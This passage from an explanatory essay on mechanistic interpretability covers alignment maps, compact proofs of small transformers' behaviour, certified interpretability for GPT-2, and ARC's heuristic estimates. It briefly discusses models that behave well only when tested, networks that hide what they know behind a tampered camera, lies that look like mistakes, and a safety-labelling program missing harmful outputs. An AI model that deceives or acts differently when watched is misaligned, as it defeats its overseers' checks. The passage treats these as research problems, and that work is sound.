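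Complicated maps did not always succeed. In another experiment, a small network was given two pairs of inputs and had to answer yes if the inputs matched within both pairs or within neither, and no if they matched within only one. The researchers could not match the network to an algorithm that begins by copying the first input, and the accuracy of the match stayed at about 50%. They think their map was too small, since the network seemed to hold the necessary information.

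### Choosing between explanations

The simplest remedy is to allow only linear maps. The results for Pythia seem to support this, because the linear map's accuracy rose along with the model's own ability. But Sutter and colleagues say they cannot turn this intuition into a formal argument, and their linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the network itself. Researchers have also found features that networks seem to store non-linearly, which a linear map could miss. Allowing only linear maps therefore means making an assumption about how a network stores information, and that assumption needs separate evidence.

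Another option is to prefer the simpler explanation. Researchers who used probes also debated this, because a large enough probe can memorise the answers instead of reading them from the network. They proposed several ways to weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity but never agreed on one. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity is enough to choose between explanations. In their experiments it did not single one out, and they see little reason to reject a completely different explanation just because it uses one more neuron.

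Testing on new inputs is more promising. Sutter and colleagues trained an alignment map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, and its accuracy was low. A map that has memorised what to do with "Juana" and "Kristi" would not be expected to work for other names. But the new inputs have to differ in the right way, because in the main experiments the maps worked on sentences not used in training, including for the random models.

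Méloux and colleagues also suggest stricter tests that require an explanation to account for all of a network's states and show that the parts it leaves out make no difference. This would exclude many of the 85 circuits if the network relies on neurons that those circuits omit. They recommend checking an explanation against several criteria instead of accepting any that scores perfectly on one.

The last possibility is to accept more than one explanation. Physicists can describe the same mechanical system by the forces on its parts or by its total energy, and both methods give the same predictions. Similarly, if two accounts of a network predict the effects of every intervention that researchers care about, the researchers can use whichever account is more convenient. But this is safe only for interventions where the two accounts make the same prediction. With the source input (4, 5, 7),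 the prediction is the same whether the network adds *b* and *c* first or *a* and *c* first. With (4, 9, 7), the first account predicts 17 and the second predicts 13.

These results are consistent with the parameters fully specifying the network's computation, since anyone who has the parameters can calculate the output of every transplant for every pair of inputs. But the parameters don't contain a standard for how complicated an alignment map can be before the map itself is performing the computation. Researchers have to supply that standard, just as philosophers had to supply one to rule out the rock. Strong reductionists can accept this, because the standard is part of the definition of "carrying out an algorithm" rather than a fact about any one network. Until researchers agree on the standard, however, "the algorithm this network uses" does not always refer to a single algorithm that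 they could deduce.

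## Deducing a network's behaviour from its weights by proof

The most literal way to deduce a network's behaviour from its parameters is to use its weights and the rules of arithmetic to prove a statement about its outputs, such as "this network picks the largest number in at least 95% of cases". Researchers can do this without determining which algorithm the network uses, but they first have to define the property in terms of inputs and outputs. That is easy for "picks the largest number" but hard for "answers honestly", so better proof methods alone would not establish that a model is honest.

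The simplest proof is to run the network on every possible input. With 64 possible tokens, there are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) sequences of four tokens, which a computer can check. There are about 1.15 × 10¹⁸ sequences of ten, and checking a billion of them a second would take more than 36 years. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that no method that treats the network as a black box can avoid checking every input in the worst case, because the network might fail on the one input left unchecked. A shorter proof therefore has to use the network's internal structure.

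### Picking the largest of four numbers

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured how much understanding a network's internals helps in proving how it behaves. They trained 151 small transformers, each with about 8,300 parameters, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks differed only in their random seeds and were correct on an average of 99.92% of all possible input sequences.

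Gross and colleagues worked out how one network finds the largest of four numbers and confirmed that the explanation fits the other networks. The network divides its attention among the four numbers, and a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as one that is smaller by 1. For the sequence 12, 30, 50, 48, about 92% of the attention goes to 50 and 8% to 48. The network then copies the numbers to its output in proportion to the attention each one gets, so 50 gets the highest score. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only one sequence in 7,000 consists entirely of such numbers.

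This account shortens the proof because attention is a weighted average. Take sequences whose largest number is 50 and whose last number is 48, and pick any wrong answer. If we ignore the order of the other two numbers, *a* and *b*, then 50 beats the wrong answer whenever

*c + g(a) + g(b) > 0*

where *c* is the contribution of 50 and 48, and *g* gives the contribution of each other number. Suppose that the network is right for 12, 12, 50, 48 and for 30, 30, 50, 48. Then *c* + 2*g*(12) and *c* + 2*g*(30) are both positive, and so is their average, *c* + *g*(12) + *g*(30). The network must therefore also be right for 12, 30, 50, 48, and nobody has to run it to find out. It is enough to check sequences with at most three different numbers, which come from at most 64³, or 262,144, choices of those numbers.

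Gross and colleagues devised 102 proof strategies. Each is a calculation that takes in a network's weights and returns a figure that its true accuracy cannot fall below. They used the amount of arithmetic as a measure of a proof's length:

| Strategy | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| run the network on every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
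| also treat many small numbers as one case | 2 million | 70.2% |
| the same, with a cruder way of bounding sums | 2 million | 34.9% |

The guarantee weakens as the proof gets shorter, because a proof must allow for the worst case in anything it doesn't examine. The proofs in the last two rows differ only in how crudely they bound the worst case. Suppose one part of a score is 0 when some number is small and 10 when it is large, while another part is 10 or 11 when the number is small and 0 or 1 when it is large. Taking the worst case of each part separately gives a guarantee of 0 + 0 = 0. But the number can't be both small and large, so the true minimum is 10. The better method moves the average of the second part into the first. The first part is then 10.5 in both cases, the remainder is at worst −0.5, and the guarantee is 10. To know where this will help, someone has to understand which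 parts vary with which numbers.

Understanding also mattered when proof length stayed the same. Some of the shorter proofs assume that attention depends only on a number's size, and they tended to give better guarantees for networks where this was closer to the truth. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats such proofs as a way to grade explanations for accuracy and simplicity, which could help researchers choose among the many algorithms that seem to fit one network. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) provides some evidence that the grading works. It uses proofs to test an explanation of networks that learned to combine elements of a mathematical group, such as the rotations of a shape. The explanation yielded good guarantees for a large fraction of the networks, and many of the others turned out to work differently.

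### How small errors add up

In the networks that pick the largest number, the dependence of attention on a number's size is about 620 times stronger than the next strongest pattern. A proof can therefore ignore everything else with only a small error if it first multiplies together the four tables of parameters that determine attention. Simplifying each table before multiplying would be quicker, but the proof would then have to assume that the four small errors combine in the worst possible way. That makes the limit on the error so much larger than the actual error that the guarantee is worthless.

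The problem gets worse with depth. Suppose that each layer adds a new error of at most 0.01 and can enlarge an existing error up to threefold. After ten layers, the limit on the total error is

*0.01 × (1 + 3 + 3² + … + 3⁹) ≈ 295.*

The actual errors may largely cancel out, but a proof can use this only if someone can show why. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases no short reason exists that a person could understand. If so, a fact about a network can follow from its weights even though every proof of it is long.

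### Larger networks

The 2024 networks had only an attention layer, and later work has added the other parts of a transformer. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studied networks that add numbers the way one adds hours on a clock. It found that the layer of neurons approximates the area under a curve, with each neuron calculating the area of one thin rectangle, and used this to look for a short proof about the layer. *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs* (Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron, 2025) proved a different kind of property for a one-layer transformer with all the usual parts. Its algorithm can prove that a given text "overwhelms" a model, meaning that nothing added after the text, up to a certain length, will change the output. This property concerns only inputs and outputs, so it needs no account of what the text is about.

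*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies the main bottleneck as having to write a new proof by hand for every model and task. It shows how to generate a proof from a crosscoder, a sparse dictionary that covers several layers at once, and applies this to a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. The errors were too large to guarantee anything about the whole model, but the method gave a meaningful guarantee within a single layer of neurons.

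Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, reached larger language models by trying to prove much less. They used the 124-million-parameter and 355-million-parameter versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019. Each guarantee covers only where the model directs its attention on one prompt and on slightly altered versions of that prompt's vectors. Earlier researchers had identified two parts of the smaller version that attend to repeated names. For tiny alterations, Zhang and colleagues could guarantee one part's behaviour on all 60 test prompts, but the other's on only one.

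That difference is useful to know, but the guarantees cover only very small alterations. By their calibration, alterations at the upper end of the range they tested are only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so the guarantees do not extend to any other text. For deeper layers, they also relied on a sampled estimate of the error, enlarged by a safety factor, which is weaker than a proof. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also proves that circuits in vision models agree with the whole model throughout a region of inputs. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes both this approach and that of Gross and colleagues as still limited to small models. Even the larger GPT-2 model has only about one five-hundredth as many parameters as GPT-3.

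### Estimates instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded Gross and colleagues' work, is looking for arguments that don't have to assume the worst case. A *heuristic argument* treats quantities as independent until someone gives a reason to connect them. It produces an estimate, which may be wrong and which further arguments can revise.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a program that raises an alarm only if three conditions hold, each true for one input in a million. If the structure of the program shows that the conditions are independent, the alarm should go off for one input in 10¹⁸. Random testing would take about 10¹⁸ tries to reveal this, whereas about three million tries are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately.

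ARC wants its estimates to be "mechanistic", meaning that they follow from a network's structure rather than from the assumption that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a crude argument gives an estimate of 0 for a network's average output, but the network then outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs. Someone relying on sampling would conclude that the average is close to 1. ARC's method would count only those 100 inputs and estimate 100 divided by the total number of possible inputs, unless it also had a structural reason to expect 1 elsewhere. ARC takes this approach to avoid trusting a model that behaves well only when it is being tested. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". It also rejected one formal version of the idea that a good estimator's errors should be unpredictable, after running into obstacles even in simple cases.

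The structural reasons need not make sense to people, because only an algorithm has to use them. ARC expects that they could be as large as the network and just as hard to read. If the approach succeeds, it will derive a network's behaviour without giving people an explanation they can use.

The latest results concern untrained networks. The principle can be illustrated with a single neuron that computes max(3*x* + 4*y*, 0). If *x* and *y* are independent and each follows the standard bell curve, then 3*x* + 4*y* follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, so the neuron's average output is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. We can work this out from the parameters 3 and 4 alone, while random sampling would typically need about 21,000 inputs to come within 1%.

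In a deeper network, the same reasoning gives only approximations. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method that calculates averages, variances and more complicated correlations for each layer from those of the layer before. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a network made only of layers of neurons.) On networks with random parameters and four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, without running the network. It also sometimes estimated the probability of an event to within 30% when the event was 100 times too rare for a similar amount of sampling to detect. It often took longer than sampling, because ARC had not optimised the programs for the hardware.

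These are strong results for random networks, but training can make a few complicated correlations important, and the method provides no way to tell which ones to track. ARC hopes to gather this information during training. ARC has another reason to watch training. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no feasible analysis of the finished code reveals more than its inputs and outputs do. Such scrambling would create a complexity barrier like the one around encrypted wages, but a record of how the network developed might offer a way around it.

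ARC's approach also assumes that very unlikely behaviour always has a reason, and ARC has stated a version of this assumption as a formal conjecture. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) proposes certain random networks as a test case for the conjecture.

### Finding gliders without the concept of a glider

So far the property was always given in advance. ARC also hopes that heuristic arguments can pick out something researchers have no definition for. ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears one cell further along a diagonal every four steps.

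ARC imagines scientists who know none of this and see only the readings of two sensors, A and B, on cells 25 apart along a diagonal. Each sensor fires 0.1% of the time. If the sensors were independent, A would fire and B would fire exactly 100 time steps later about 0.0001% of the time, but this happens 0.01% of the time. The scientists suspect that something travels from A to B. They train a model that reproduces the readings, and ARC supposes that the model fills a grid at random, with 10% of the cells alive, and applies the rules.

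An argument that treats every cell as independent predicts no link between the sensors. A better argument accounts for gliders. The five cells of a glider appear in the starting grid by chance, with a probability of about 0.004% per cell. If nothing is in the way, the rules carry the glider past A and, 100 steps later, past B. Including this raises the estimate from 0.0001% to about 0.004%, which is still too low but explains much of the connection.

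The scientists can use the argument as a detector. When B fires 100 steps after A, they check whether the events in the argument took place in the model's grid. If one glider passed A and a different one passed B, those events did not take place, so the detector rejects the case even though the sensor readings are the same. A program could run this check without anyone recognising the five cells as an object.

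The example partly answers the harder version of the problem of definition, in which someone has to arrive at a concept from the lower level. Searching for closed levels means looking for groupings whose future can be predicted from their own present state, while ARC looks for the cause of a correlation that people have already noticed. People therefore still supply the correlation, and anything that left no trace in the sensors would go unnoticed. The example is also a thought experiment, and ARC already knew what a glider is when it wrote the argument.

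ARC discusses two difficulties. The first is that other patterns might occasionally trigger both sensors, so the full explanation would cover more than gliders. The scientists could reject any case that they can leave out while still explaining, say, 99.9% of the correlation. The second is that a glider might come from a "glider gun", a large pattern that produces one glider after another. In the argument, gliders arise by chance in the starting grid, so the detector would wrongly reject gliders that come from a gun. ARC suggests looking for the *latest* common cause of the two readings, which would be the glider itself rather than whatever produced it, but does not know whether this can work.

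Finding such arguments in a real network may also be impractical. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* notes that once someone has formally defined "explanation", finding one becomes a well-posed search problem. It offers reasons to think the search might take no more compute than training the network, but no strong argument that this is always true.

### Matching a network's physics to ours

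ARC's intended application comes from its report *Eliciting latent knowledge*, which imagines an AI system guarding a diamond in a vault. A network predicts what the vault's cameras will show if the system takes a given action. Even if the network's output is correct and the cameras show a diamond, the diamond itself may be gone, because a thief could have put a picture in front of the camera. The network may represent whether the diamond is still there, and researchers would like to read that from the network. ARC hopes to treat the diamond as it treated the glider, as the usual reason the cameras show one. In 2026, a researcher at ARC wrote that nobody had yet turned this hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

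A more direct idea is to search for a reduction of the kind Nagel described. Researchers would write down human physics formally and treat the network as another theory of the world. They would look for a proof that the network's theory agrees with human physics under normal conditions, as general relativity agrees with Newton's theory when gravity is weak and speeds are low. The proof would link the network's variables to human ones, and researchers could use those links to find where the network predicts the diamond will be. The idea assumes unlimited computing power, so it is about what is possible in principle.

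One objection is that the network may not contain anything like a physical theory. It could mix large-scale and small-scale variables, switch between several models of the world, or rely on rules of thumb. A supporter can reply that if human physics describes the world well and the network predicts it well, there should be a best match between them. But the adder's voltages can be read perfectly as addition in two ways, so the best match need not be unique. The search would also need a limit on how complicated the links can be, because alignment maps of unlimited complexity can match a network to an algorithm it doesn't use. Links that hold under normal conditions might also fail when a thief tampers with a camera, which is when researchers would need them.

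Even a successful match would cover only what human physics can express. It might locate a lattice of carbon atoms, but physics has no term for "theft" or "employee". Theorems about inputs and outputs also cannot distinguish a lie from a mistake. Two networks could give the same answer to every question, with one false answer being a mistake in the first and a lie in the second because only the second represents the truth. A definition of honesty therefore has to mention what the network represents, which requires a standard for reading its activations. Once someone has supplied that definition, researchers could use proofs and heuristic estimates to test whether a network meets it.

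ARC sometimes avoids having to define "catastrophic" by using a second program to label outputs as catastrophic or safe. A good estimator could then estimate how often the second program labels an output catastrophic, which is a precise quantity. But if the network can produce harmful outputs that the second program labels safe, even an exact estimate of that quantity could be far from the true frequency of harmful outputs.
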